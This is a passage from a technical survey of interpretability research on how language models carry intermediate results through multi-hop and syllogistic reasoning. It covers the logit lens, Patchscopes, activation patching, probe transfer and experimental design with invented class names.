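The test should then vary the number of premises and place the edited one at the start, in the middle and at the end of the list. It should also include a premise that continues the chain, such as "every blick is a wug". The model should then accept "every dax is a wug" when the prompt says "every dax is a blick", and reject it when that premise is reversed to "every blick is a dax".

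## Following the intermediate result from one step to the next

To get from "dax" to "wug", a model has to find "blick" and then use it to look up "wug". Most research on how models pass along an intermediate result like this has used facts learned in training, not premises given in a prompt. A typical *two-hop question* asks for the capital of the country where a landmark stands. If f maps a landmark x to its country and g maps a country to its capital, the answer is g(f(x)). The country, f(x), is the *bridge entity*, and the question doesn't name it. For the landmark Taq-i Kisra, the bridge entity is Iraq and the answer is Baghdad.

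Models often know both facts needed to answer a two-hop question and still get it wrong. The *compositionality gap* (Press et al., 2022) is the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong among those for which it gets both single hops right. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) measured it on four tasks in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* The gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 39% in the largest (405 billion), but didn't improve between 70 billion and 405 billion.

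The prompts gave ten pairs of inputs and answers, such as landmarks and capitals, without naming the relations. When they also included an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster with model size, and the 70-billion-parameter model came much closer to closing it. Some of the original gap therefore probably arose because the models failed to infer the task.

### The procedure

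A full test of the intermediate step has four parts:

1. Ask about each hop separately and keep only the questions where the model gets both right.
2. Discard questions whose answers the model can guess from part of the wording.
3. Look for the bridge entity in the activations while the model answers.
4. Replace it with a different bridge and check that the answer changes to match.

For the second part, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, gave the model two incomplete versions of each question. One left out the starting entity and the other left out the first relation. Without the first relation, for example, a question about the capital of a landmark's country would become one about the capital of the landmark. A model that still answers correctly may be relying on a direct association. They kept a question only if the model got both single hops right and failed both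 incomplete versions in all five languages they studied. For Llama 3.1 70B in English, 10,059 of 82,020 questions met these criteria, and the model answered 3,538 of them (35%) correctly.

For the fourth part, replacing Iraq with Japan should change the answer to Tokyo.

### Two ways to read the bridge

The logit lens turns an activation into a ranked list of tokens, so it can show whether "Iraq" ranks highly before "Baghdad" does. It can identify only the first token of a name, so Khandelwal and Pavlick discarded examples whose bridge and answer begin with the same token, like "modern" and its Spanish translation "moderno". The lens also misses any bridge that the model doesn't store in roughly the form it uses for output.

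*Patchscopes* uses the model itself to describe an activation. The investigator patches the activation into a second prompt and reads what the model writes next. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a prompt with short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, followed by a placeholder. If patching an activation into the placeholder leads the model to write that Iraq is a country in the Middle East, the activation probably carried something about Iraq.

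Patchscopes can find information in more forms than the logit lens can, but it can produce false positives. Activations from early layers often produce nearly random text, and random text about countries and cities will sometimes mention the right one. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis after discarding the 90% of outputs least similar to the question. False positives can also occur when the model infers the bridge during the second run, which filtering doesn't prevent. An activation that represents only the film *Cape Fear* might lead the model to write that Martin Scorsese directed it, even if the model never retrieved Scorsese while answering the original question.

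### When the bridge is readable

Khandelwal and Pavlick built 18 tasks, including factual questions, arithmetic and translation. Their main analysis used a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and the 12 tasks where it got at least ten eligible examples right. They scored the bridge by its reciprocal rank in the logit lens (1 for the top token, ½ for the second) and took the highest score across layers.

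In one task, the model had to translate a word's antonym into Spanish, as in "bogus", "authentic", "auténtico". The English antonym became readable before the Spanish answer in nearly every example. When the model had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director almost never became readable, even though the model answered correctly. Tasks with the same structure could also differ, since adding 10 and doubling left different traces from adding 100 and doubling. Overall, 82% of examples scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so the intermediate result was usually either nearly absent or clearly readable.

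The best predictor of the difference was how directly the model's vectors linked inputs to answers. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for a single vector t such that

output vector of g(f(x)) ≈ input vector of x + t

for every x. The better this equation fitted a task, the less readable the bridge was (r² = 0.65, with an average of 0.66 over several models). A possible explanation is that training had made some two-hop relations so familiar that the model treated each as a single relation.

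This is a correlation over a dozen tasks, and the researchers didn't change the vectors to see whether the model's method changed too. The correlation also fell to 0.30 when they measured the readability of the intermediate result with a version of Patchscopes. Readability was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22), and within individual tasks the intermediate result was often readable when the final answer was wrong. Investigators therefore can't rely on readability to tell whether the model answered correctly.

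### Replacing the bridge

To test whether the model used the intermediate result, Khandelwal and Pavlick patched activations between tasks that share a first hop. They took an activation from a run translating one word's antonym into German, at the point where the antonym was most readable, and put it into a run translating another word's antonym into Spanish. If the activation carried only the antonym, the model should have given the first word's antonym in Spanish.

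The average score for that answer rose by 0.20, but the score for the new antonym in German rose by 0.24, and the score for the original answer fell by 0.95. The patch removed the old bridge far more reliably than it supplied a new one, and it evidently also carried some information about German. Effects were smaller in tasks about products and companies, but there too they were larger when the bridge had been readable.

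*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) reports a clearer result for Gemma-2-27B. Its prompts were lists such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," where the next word should be "Ottawa". The replacement activations came from prompts that paired universities with their countries' telephone codes. If activations from a prompt about a Swiss university make the model answer "Bern", the model can't have copied that prompt's answer, which was 41.

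The researchers patched two attention heads in one layer, at the final token. Before the patch, the capital of the new country typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands among the model's likely answers. After the patch, it was in the top ten at least 73% of the time and ranked first more than 40% of the time. These two heads therefore carry the country in a form that the model can use to answer different questions about it. A 2-billion-parameter model from the same family had a weaker and noisier version of the mechanism.

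### Heads that carry the bridge

Kim and colleagues looked for heads of this kind by comparing three types of question. One asks for the bridge, another asks the full two-hop question, and the last names the bridge and asks only for the second hop. A head that carries an inferred bridge should matter for the first two types but not when the question supplies the bridge. They estimated each head's importance for each type, put the estimates on a common scale and combined them:

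score = importance for the first hop + importance for both hops − importance for the second hop.

If a head has importance 3 for the first hop and for the full question but 0 for the second hop alone, its score is 6. A head with importance 3 for all three scores 3, because the subtraction cancels only one of the two additions. The formula therefore gives higher scores to heads that carry the bridge but doesn't exclude heads that matter for every question. Importance for the full question largely determined the ranking, and its rank correlation with the complete score was 0.962.

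The researchers then replaced each candidate head's output with its average and kept the heads whose replacement made correct answers less likely. This left a set of heads that worked across all five languages: 70 of 5,120 in Llama 3.1 70B and 42 of 5,120 in Qwen 2.5 72B. Disabling Llama's 70 heads together reduced the probability of the correct answer by a factor of about 5 to 8 on average, depending on the language. Disabling the same number of random heads from the same layers reduced it by a factor of less than 1.06.

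Kim and colleagues also doubled the output of these heads on questions that a model had answered correctly in English but not in another language. This corrected between 37% and 52% of Llama's errors and between 12% and 35% of Qwen's, compared with averages of 10% and 5% for random heads. So in many of these cases the model already had the knowledge it needed.

The tests on the whole group of heads used only two-hop questions. If these heads are specific to combining facts, disabling them should hardly change accuracy on questions that name the bridge. The researchers also didn't replace one bridge with another in these heads, so the evidence that the heads carry a particular bridge is weaker than in the experiment with telephone codes.

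### Which becomes readable first

If a model works through a question hop by hop, each bridge should become readable at an earlier layer than anything that depends on it. Liu and colleagues tested this on two- to four-hop questions from MQuAKE, a benchmark that lists the intermediate facts. They used Llama 3 8B and GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, and analysed questions for which the model got every hop and the final answer right.

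They looked for the first bridge at the last token of the question's subject and for the final answer at the last token of the question. The table gives the average earliest layer at which Patchscopes found each one in Llama, and the share of questions in which the answer appeared before the bridge.

| Hops | First bridge | Final answer | Answer appeared first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | layer 4.6 | layer 10.1 | 37% |
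| 3 | layer 4.1 | layer 4.6 | 46% |
| 4 | layer 5.6 | layer 4.2 | 70% |

Liu and colleagues call the reversed order *layer-order inversion*. On two-hop questions, the average order is as expected, which may be why earlier studies, most of which used two hops, supported the hop-by-hop account. But the reversal on four-hop questions is small. After the researchers filtered out outputs largely unrelated to the question, the first bridge appeared at layer 5.9 on average, and the answer at 5.8 with one filter and 5.1 with another. In GPT-J, the first bridge still came well before the answer on four-hop questions, at layer 5.4 compared with 9.5.

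The researchers propose that early layers recall many facts associated with the question, including possible final answers, and that attention in later layers selects among them. To test whether the early recall matters, they disrupted individual activations and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, disrupting early layers at the last few tokens lowered this probability more than disrupting the subject did, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama, it lowered the probability much less than disrupting the subject did. The Llama result fits poorly with their explanation, because Llama is the model in which the answer tended to appear before the first bridge.

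An early answer could also be a guess, because a question that ends by asking for a capital makes well-known capitals likely whatever its subject. An investigator could check by changing the subject, keeping the rest of the wording, and counting how often Patchscopes still finds the original answer. If it finds that answer almost as often as with the original subject, the early reading is little evidence that the model followed the chain.

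The hop-by-hop account could still be true despite these results if the model computes the bridge in a form that Patchscopes can't read until later. But even if the bridge appears before the answer on two-hop questions, investigators can't assume the same order on longer ones.

### When the second hop can't use the bridge

A model may retrieve the right bridge and still be unable to use it. The first hop produces the bridge as an output, but the model learned the second hop with the bridge as an input token, and training does not necessarily make the two representations match.

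In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trained small networks from scratch on facts of the form (a, r₁) → b and (b, r₂) → c, where a, b and c are entities and r₁ and r₂ are relations. The networks learned the single facts but failed to answer (a, r₁, r₂), a kind of question that never appeared in training. When the researchers took the activation that a network produced for (a, r₁) and put it in place of b in (b, r₂), the network failed to produce c, so the first hop's output did not work as b in the second hop.

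Lin and colleagues then added examples in which the network had only to repeat the bridge, b → b. They call these an *identity bridge*. In the simplest version of the task, accuracy on the unseen combinations rose to almost 100%, although the networks had still seen no two-hop questions. Accuracy declined steadily as the researchers increased the number of first-hop relations from one to nine.

The obvious explanation is that repeating b teaches the network to treat the two forms as equivalent. However, Lin and colleagues found that a one-layer model with no room for an intermediate step could also solve the task. In this model, every input token adds a fixed set of scores to the possible outputs, and the highest total wins. The scores in this table are invented to illustrate the mechanism:

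| Input | b₁ | b₂ | c₁ | c₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b₁ | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| r₁ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| r₂ | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| a₁ and r₁ | **5** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| b₁ and r₂ | 3 | 0 | **7** | 5 |
| a₁, r₁ and r₂ | 5 | 2 | **6** | 5 |

The relations only select the type of answer, with r₁ raising the scores of bridges and r₂ raising those of final answers. The two-hop answer is right because a₁ gives one point to c₁, although no training example requires it to. Training tends to find solutions in which different inputs share a pattern. The rows for a₁ and b₁ must both raise the score of b₁, and the row for b₁ must also raise the score of c₁, so the row for a₁ picks up some of that effect on c₁. Without the b → b examples, the two rows have less in common and the extra point disappears, leaving b₁, c₁ and c₂ tied at 5.

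For the simplest version of the task with many entities, Lin and colleagues proved that this one-layer model gets every unseen combination right with the identity bridge and every one wrong without it. They call this solution a shortcut because it links a directly to c. Standard GPT-2 networks showed similar patterns of scores and a similar loss of accuracy as the task became more complex. So training on b → b can restore correct answers without producing step-by-step inference. The networks did better on complex tasks when the researchers used smaller initial weights or penalised large weights more heavily. In those networks, the activation for (a, r₁) also moved closer to the one for b, as a usable bridge would require.

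Something similar may happen in large models. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned several large models on single facts, then gave them prompts that left out the first relation, such as one asking in which city a novel was born rather than in which city its author was born. When fine-tuning enabled a model to answer the full two-hop question, it also made the author's birthplace a more likely answer to the incomplete one.

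In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer network on 40,000 single facts about 2,000 invented entities and 273,600 two-hop questions. They kept 5% of the facts out of all the two-hop training questions, so the network learned those facts only on their own. It could eventually use one of them as the first hop of a new question, but it never learned to use one as the second.

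The bridge became readable around layer 5, where the researchers replaced it with an activation for the same entity from another fact. By the end of training, the network usually still gave the right answer after this swap, so the bridge had taken a consistent form and was not the problem. Adding random noise instead lowered accuracy, which confirmed that the network was using that activation.

The problem was where the network had stored the second fact. When it answered a single-hop question, the lower layers looked up the answer and the upper layers only converted it into output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers found the bridge, so the upper layers had to look up the second fact. They had learned to do this only for facts that had been used as second hops in training.

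Zhang and colleagues therefore built a version whose top four layers share weights with the bottom four, so whatever the lower layers learn is also available for the second lookup. Accuracy rose from near chance to 97% when only the second fact was new to two-hop questions, and to 84% when both were. A Llama-style design reached 83% and 54%.

### Written steps

Writing down the bridge avoids both obstacles. Once a model has written "Iraq", the word is an ordinary input token, and the model can look up the capital with the same layers it would use for a single-hop question. Khandelwal and Pavlick found a smaller compositionality gap in models that reason in writing before they answer. The gap was 31% for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons this way, and 41% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't. It was 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 49% for GPT-4o, though other differences between the OpenAI models may have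 contributed.

But a model can also write a correct step and get its answer some other way. To find out whether the answer depends on the step, an investigator can edit the text and let the model continue. *LIFT* (2025) measures the effect of a step by how much the answer's probability falls after the edit:

effect of a step = log p(answer, original reasoning) − log p(answer, edited reasoning).

If the edit lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, the effect is log 3, or about 1.1. But a confusing sentence might lower the probability just as much, so a large effect doesn't show that the model drew a conclusion from the step.

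As with activations, a better test predicts the new answer. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) uses tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate result into the answer, for instance by adding up the scores on a marking rubric, so each edit has exactly one correct answer. Some edits correct an intermediate result that the model got wrong, and others introduce a change that calls for a different answer. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) applies the same principle to interventions inside the model and counts a success only if the answer changes to the predicted one. It also runs the usual text-based test on the same items to show where the two methods disagree.

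The test also depends on how much of the later reasoning stays in place. If the investigator changes one line and keeps the rest, the model may follow the unchanged lines instead. *Project Ariadne* (2026) has the model write all the later steps and the answer again. This measures the line's total effect, including its effect through later lines, but also gives the model a chance to correct the changed line.

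Suppose the taxonomy's premises are that every dax is a blick, every blick is a wug, every wug is a zorp, and every gront is a tove. After the model writes "so every dax is a wug", the investigator changes "wug" to "gront". The model then continues, writing either that daxes are zorps or that they are toves.

| What the model does next | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Concludes that daxes are toves | the conclusion depends on the written line |
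| Points out the mistake and concludes that daxes are zorps | the model read the line and checked it against the premises |
| Concludes that daxes are zorps without comment | the line had little effect, or the model corrected it silently |
| Gives some other answer | the edit disrupted the reasoning |

A model that reasons well may give the answer in the second row, so a test that rewards only answers that follow the edit would penalise it. To separate the two explanations in the third row, the investigator could stop later tokens from attending to the premises. The model could then no longer work out the answer again from them, so if it still outputs "zorp", it had probably stored the conclusion before reaching the edited line. As a control, the investigator could make the same false statement about an unrelated class, such as "so every fep is a gront", which should not lead the model to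 conclude that daxes are toves.

### Syllogisms and class chains

*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) traces a simple inclusion chain inside a model, which has to supply the last word of "all A are B, all B are C, therefore all A are C". The researchers altered the middle term, B, and used patching to find where in the model the change affected the answer.

Induction heads at the second mention of B matched it with the first. The token for C then attended to that second mention more than to any other token, with an average weight of 0.15. The model therefore seems to partly connect the premises while still processing them. The researchers also identified what they call a middle-term suppression head, which appears to make B a less likely answer.

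Suppression could produce the right word without any inference about inclusion. Both B and C truthfully complete "all A are", but B has appeared twice, so a model that avoids the repeated word will output C. Adding an unconnected premise, "all D are E", would test whether the model is only avoiding repetition, because E has also appeared only once. The investigator could also ask the model to complete "all C are", which has no answer in the premises.

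Finding induction heads isn't enough either, because the match-and-copy network that Geerts and colleagues trained also relied on them. When the researchers kept only two heads in the network's second layer and varied one of them, accuracy rose in proportion to how strongly that head attended to the matching item.

The findings on factual recall only partly extend to inclusion. Direct associations seem to explain many answers that models reach without a readable intermediate result, and using invented classes largely rules these associations out. The second obstacle, a fact that only the lower layers can look up, may not arise in the same way, since the model can use attention to find "every blick is a wug" in the prompt. The earlier results on chains of invented relations fit this, as models did much better with facts in the prompt than with facts learned in training. But even when the premises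 are in the prompt, the model has to represent "blick" after the first step in a form that the next step can start from.

Inclusion also makes the bridge harder to identify. Iraq is not a possible answer to a question about a capital, but "blick" is a correct answer to "what are daxes?" If "blick" appears before "wug" in the logit lens, both may be candidate answers rather than steps in an inference. A yes-or-no question such as "is every dax a wug?" has the same answer for many bridges, so the answer can't show which one the model used.

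Using two separate chains solves both problems. The premises could be "every dax is a blick", "every blick is a wug", "every fep is a gront" and "every gront is a zorp", and the model could be asked for the broadest class that contains daxes. Replacing "blick" with "gront" should change the answer from "wug" to "zorp". The replacement should come from a prompt in which gronts belong to some other class, so that it can't carry "zorp" with it. Because the model may combine the premises while reading them, the investigator should try the replacement at the premise tokens as well as at the end of the question.

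## Checking that a term keeps its meaning across steps and contexts

A model can find "blick" and carry it into the next step, but the inference still fails if the word's meaning has changed. The earlier bat example fails this way: every bat is a mammal, and this piece of sports equipment is a bat, so it is a mammal. Logicians call this *equivocation*. In a syllogism it produces the *fallacy of four terms*, which *Follow My Lead* (2025) defines as having four terms instead of the required three. Here the four are mammals, the piece of sports equipment and two kinds of bat.

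### Arguments that depend on one word

A model could reject that conclusion using only the fact that no sports equipment is a mammal. To test whether it detected the shift in meaning, an investigator can vary whether the word keeps its meaning independently of whether the conclusion is true.

| Argument | Does it follow? | Answer from matching words | Answer from judging the conclusion's truth |
|---|---|---|---|
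| Every bat is a mammal. This piece of sports equipment is a bat. So it is a mammal. | no | yes | no |
| Every bat (the flying animal) weighs under five kilograms. This piece of sports equipment is a bat. So it weighs under five kilograms. | no | yes | yes |
| Every bat is a mammal. The animal in this cave is a bat. So it is a mammal. | yes | yes | yes |
| Every racket is a mammal. This piece of sports equipment is a racket. So it is a mammal. | yes | yes | no |

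Each shortcut gets only two of the four right. The argument about weight specifies the flying animal because its first premise would otherwise be true of both kinds of bat. In a real test, every item should include a note like this, so that its presence doesn't give away the answer.

A model may accept the argument about sports equipment without confusing the two senses of "bat", because if the word means the animal throughout, the argument is valid and only the second premise is false. The investigator should therefore tell the model to take each premise as its speaker intended, and ask separately what "bat" means in each. If the model names both senses correctly but still accepts the conclusion, it has the information but doesn't apply it to the inference. Giving the same sense twice shows that it has misread a premise.

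*Reason from Fallacy* (2024) illustrates equivocation with the premises that all stars are exploding balls of gas and that Cyrus is a star. Invented words are again safer than textbook examples like this. A prompt might explain that zoologists use "blick" for a kind of animal and carpenters use it for a kind of tool. A zoologist then says that every dax is a blick, and a carpenter says that every blick is a wug. It doesn't follow that every dax is a wug, though it would if both speakers were zoologists or both were carpenters. These versions differ by only a word or two, and the answer can't be inferred from either speaker's profession alone.

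In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested equivocation in a looser setting, where a model that has answered correctly is given arguments for a false claim. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly at first and, after the false claim was asserted without an argument, either still answered correctly or became unsure about. They then presented up to three fallacious arguments for the same claim and repeated the question after each one. On one of their four question sets, Llama-3.1-405B avoided a wrong answer throughout in only 19% of cases when the arguments relied on equivocation, compared with 65% for GPT-4 and 92% for DeepSeek-V3. When the arguments were red herrings, which change the subject, the same Llama model did so in 90% of cases. Larger Llama models did better on average across fallacies, but on equivocation the 70-billion-parameter model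 did worse than the 8-billion one (8% against 15%).

These models are now several generations old. The arguments also mixed true facts with invented ones, so a model may have changed its answer because it treated an invented fact as true rather than because it missed a shift in meaning. A control argument with the same invented facts but consistent terms would distinguish these two causes.

### Vectors, codes and meanings

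Three things can happen to "blick" between one premise and the next. The model can add information about the surrounding text to the word's vector, represent the same meaning in a different format, or start using "blick" to stand for a different class.

Researchers often compare two activations by *cosine similarity*, which measures the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u·v) ÷ (|u| |v|).

Cosine similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. *Cosine distance* is 1 minus this value. To see why neither measure is enough, suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for animals and −1 for tools, and the second carries information about the surrounding text.

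| What happens to "blick" | Vector in the first premise | Vector in the second premise | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gains information about the text and still means an animal | (1, 0) | (1, 3) | 0.32 |
| It changes from an animal to a tool | (1, 10) | (−1, 10) | 0.98 |
| It still means an animal, but the model now uses −1 for animals and 1 for tools | (1, 10) | (−1, 10) | 0.98 |

The similarity is low where the meaning stays the same and high where it reverses. A change of meaning and a change of code can even produce identical vectors for "blick", so telling them apart requires measuring other words too. If "dog" has also moved from 1 to −1 and "hammer" from −1 to 1, the code has changed. If "dog" and "hammer" have stayed where they were, "blick" has changed its meaning.

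Real models show a similar mismatch between distance and meaning. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compared activations for the same ambiguous word in two sentences. In Qwen2.5-32B, the median cosine distance rose from 0.38 in early layers to 0.63 in middle layers, then fell to 0.42 in late layers, but the model's next-word predictions differed most in the late layers. Measuring only late-layer distance would have underestimated how differently the model was treating the two uses.

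The control sentences swapped the order of words whose meaning stayed the same, as in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B, the median distance was 0.22 for these words and 0.55 for words with two unrelated meanings. Distance therefore reflects meaning on average, but it also changes when only a word's place and role change, as they do for "blick".

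Some of the example sentences make the comparison harder to interpret. In "The bank of the river was muddy", the word "river" clarifies the meaning of "bank" but comes after it, so it can't affect a left-to-right model's activation at "bank". These tests should put the clarifying words before the ambiguous one.

Invented words give researchers more control over which senses a model learns. In *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) merged unrelated words into artificial homonyms, such as "structalade" for "structure" and "marmalade", and related words into artificial hypernyms, such as "papango" for "mango" and "papaya". They put these words into recipes and children's stories and trained small GPT-2 models on the altered texts. When a sentence made clear that "structalade" meant marmalade, the activation at the end of the sentence moved closer to the activation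 for a sentence about marmalade, mainly in the middle layers. Activations for the artificial hypernyms hardly moved.

The middle term of an inclusion chain must keep its broader meaning, so "every papango is a fruit" should cover both mangoes and papayas. The lack of movement is weak evidence that the models kept that meaning, since mangoes and papayas are so similar that there was little room to move. The clarified sentences also contained the word "marmalade", which may explain part of the shift for homonyms.

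### Testing the term inside the model

An investigator can train a probe on one premise and apply it, unchanged, to another. For "blick", the probe might separate animals from tools, with other invented words as training data. If it also works on the second premise, both premises use a code that the same probe can read. If it fails there, the investigator should train a new probe on the second premise. A new probe that gives the same answers suggests that the meaning has survived in a different code. (The usual controls for memorised words still apply.)

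A probe's failure to transfer doesn't show that the information has disappeared, as *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) points out. In one of its tests, unchanged probes were 20.6% to 28.9% accurate on new text with numbered sentences, but only 11% to 12% accurate after the researchers removed the numbers. Removing the numbers also shortened the text and moved every later token.

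Probes can also transfer between activations that look quite different. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that the activations of Llama 3.1 8B before "Step 1", "Step 2" and later steps of a written solution occupied separate regions. A term's vector may therefore change just because the model has reached a later step. They trained probes to identify the step and applied them to solutions written without a prescribed format. The average cosine similarity between the two sets of activations was only about 0.41, yet the probes' accuracy at the best layers was between 0.83 and 0.93. Probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.59. The probes identified the model's progress through a solution, not the meaning of a word, but they show that information can stay encoded in the same way even when the vectors change a lot.

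Instead of comparing a word with its earlier self, an investigator can compare its relations to other words at each point. Suppose the model changes its code by rotating every vector in the same way, so that a becomes Ra and b becomes Rb. Then

(Ra)·(Rb) = a·b,

so the similarity between "blick" and "wug" is the same before and after, even if each word now points in a new direction. If only "blick" has moved, its similarities to other words will usually change. Codes can also change in ways that stretch distances, so it's safer to ask about particular relations, such as whether the model still places daxes among the blicks, with a probe trained separately at each point.

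Neither method shows whether the model can use the term in its new place. To test that, an investigator can move an activation from one step to another and check whether the model still completes the inference correctly. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, ran this test on small networks trained from scratch on two-hop questions. They took the activation that should represent the intermediate entity in one question and put it into a different question. They counted the transfer as a success only if the network then applied the new question's second relation to the transferred entity and gave exactly the right answer.

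While the network was still memorising its training data, the logit lens revealed the intermediate entity 92% of the time for facts that also appeared in the two-hop training questions. But transfers almost never succeeded until the network could answer new questions. By then, activations for the same entity from different questions had also become more similar in direction. Cosine similarity can therefore help show that a network has formed a reusable representation, although this correlation doesn't show that the similarity caused the improvement.

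### "Blick" in two premises

The prompt with two zoologists is well suited to combining these tests. "Blick" is the containing class in the first premise and the contained class in the second, but it means an animal in both, and the explanation of the word comes before both premises. The investigator trains one probe on words at the end of the first premise and another on words at the start of the second, then asks the model whether every dax is a wug.

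| First-premise probe applied to the second "blick" | Second-premise probe | Model's answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal | animal | yes | the meaning stayed the same, however much the vector changed |
| wrong about most words | animal | yes | the code changed, and the model can still use the term |
| wrong about most words | animal | no | the code changed, and the next step may be unable to read it |
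| tool, but right about other words | tool | no | "blick" changed its meaning |
| animal | animal | no | the meaning stayed the same and the fault is elsewhere, perhaps in binding |
| tool, but right about other words | tool | yes | the model answered without using the information that the probe reads |

An investigator can test whether "blick" changed its meaning by replacing the activation at the second "blick" with one from the same place in a prompt where the model treated the word as an animal. If the change of meaning caused the error, the answer should become yes. In the opposite test, putting the activation at "blick" from the carpenter prompt into the prompt with two zoologists should change a correct yes to no. If the answer doesn't change, the model may still be taking the meaning from the nearby word "zoologist", so the investigator may have to replace several activations.

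Moving the activation for "blick" directly from the first premise to the second is a stricter test, because the activation also encodes the word's role in the first premise. If the inference fails, the investigator should repeat the move with another word whose meaning the probes show to be constant. If the inference fails again, the change of role is probably responsible. If the model still draws the conclusion with "blick", the investigator should also substitute the activation for an unrelated class. If the model accepts the conclusion even then, it may not be using the activation at that position.

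### A factuality direction that reverses

Over a longer text, even a well-tested probe can start giving the wrong answers. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, examined this mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. They used yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and trained a classifier on the activation at the word "Yes" or "No" to predict whether that answer was factual. They then added up the difference between its scores for the right and wrong answers:

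margin = Σ [score(right answer) − score(wrong answer)].

If the right answer to a question scores 2 and the wrong one scores −1, that question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores are swapped, it subtracts 3.

In a warm-up experiment, the researchers told the model it was opposite day and gave it two examples of reversed answers. The margin became negative even for general science questions that the classifier had not seen. A direction that separated ethical from unethical answers also reversed. The classifier might therefore have been detecting which answer the situation called for, which is usually the factual one. To rule this out, the researchers added opposite-day prompts to the training data and used the resulting, more robust direction in their main experiments.

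They then replayed two conversations that other models had produced, as if Gemma had taken part. One was about whether the model was conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general questions but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. Gemma's accuracy on questions about chakras also fell from 77.8% to zero, while its accuracy on general factual questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

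On opposite day, almost everything reversed together, as it would if the code had changed. In the longer conversations, the results for general questions stayed stable, which rules out a simple reversal of the whole code. But words such as "qualia" may still have kept their meaning, since the model could interpret a question the same way but answer it differently because it was playing a different role.

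Lampinen and colleagues favour this explanation. When Gemma played both sides of an argument about its own consciousness, the factuality scores flipped each time it changed sides. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun had very little effect on the scores. A story about a conscious language model had somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations. The scores partly recovered when the researchers ended the chakra conversation with the model criticising its earlier answers.

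The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed similar but somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4-billion version showed little change. The 4-billion version may have been worse at using the conversation, so the researchers could not attribute the difference to size alone.

In another experiment, they steered the model just before it answered, along a direction that normally makes it more likely to say yes. After the chakra conversation, this steering made it more likely to say no, though it worked as usual after the conversation about consciousness. An intervention that works in one long conversation therefore may not work in another.

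Lampinen and colleagues describe this as a problem of *construct validity*, or whether a measure captures the concept it claims to measure. A direction that matches factuality in some contexts may not do so in others. For the taxonomy, an investigator who trains an inclusion probe on short prompts should therefore test it again on known inclusions within the long prompt, covering both the classes under discussion and unrelated ones. A probe tested only on the unrelated classes could look reliable and still be wrong about daxes. Lampinen and colleagues studied few conversations, and because they read activations after the answer had appeared, they could not show directly that the reversed representations caused the answers.

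### Renamed actions in a planning puzzle

A word's representation sometimes has to change before a model can reason well. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) studied block-stacking puzzles in which misleading words replace the usual ones but the rules stay the same. For example, "attack" means "pick up", and "craves" means "is on top of". QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles but only 35% in the original renamed version, for which it wrote about 16,000 tokens on average.

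The researchers created 14 more sets of names. Accuracy ranged from 5% to 47%, and it was lowest when the new names suggested a coherent but different activity, such as planting and harvesting, evidently because the words' usual meanings interfered. The researchers excluded one set, made up of random strings, from their analysis of the activations because it led the model to recognise the original puzzle.

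To track a word's representation, the researchers averaged its activations at different points in the reasoning and subtracted the average for all actions. The representations of different names for the same action became more similar until about 7,000 tokens into the reasoning, and remained less similar to those of names for other actions. For example, "attack", which stood for picking up a block, moved towards the representation that the model used for that action whatever its name.

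To test whether this change helped, they mixed refined vectors from late in successful solutions into the early reasoning on new puzzles. The mixture was two-thirds the original activation and one-third the refined vector, rescaled to the original length. Accuracy rose by up to 10 percentage points for some sets of names, though the average gain was smaller. From layer 20 onwards, vectors averaged over all the sets of names helped most, followed by vectors from the same set, and both did better than random vectors. In early layers, random vectors also helped, perhaps because they weakened the words' misleading everyday meanings.

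Two further interventions support the conclusion. When the researchers replaced the activations with vectors averaged over the sets of names, results were better with each vector matched to the right action than with the vectors shuffled. At the best choice of layers, subtracting the refined vectors reduced accuracy by an average of 2.9 percentage points more than subtracting shuffled ones. These effects are modest and come from one model and one kind of puzzle. The shuffled vectors also produced unexplained improvements around layer 30.

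The model that QwQ was built from showed a similar change when it processed the same written reasoning. A model may therefore not need training for long reasoning to adapt its representations, but this training does lead it to write enough text for the adaptation to be useful.

### Changes in wording

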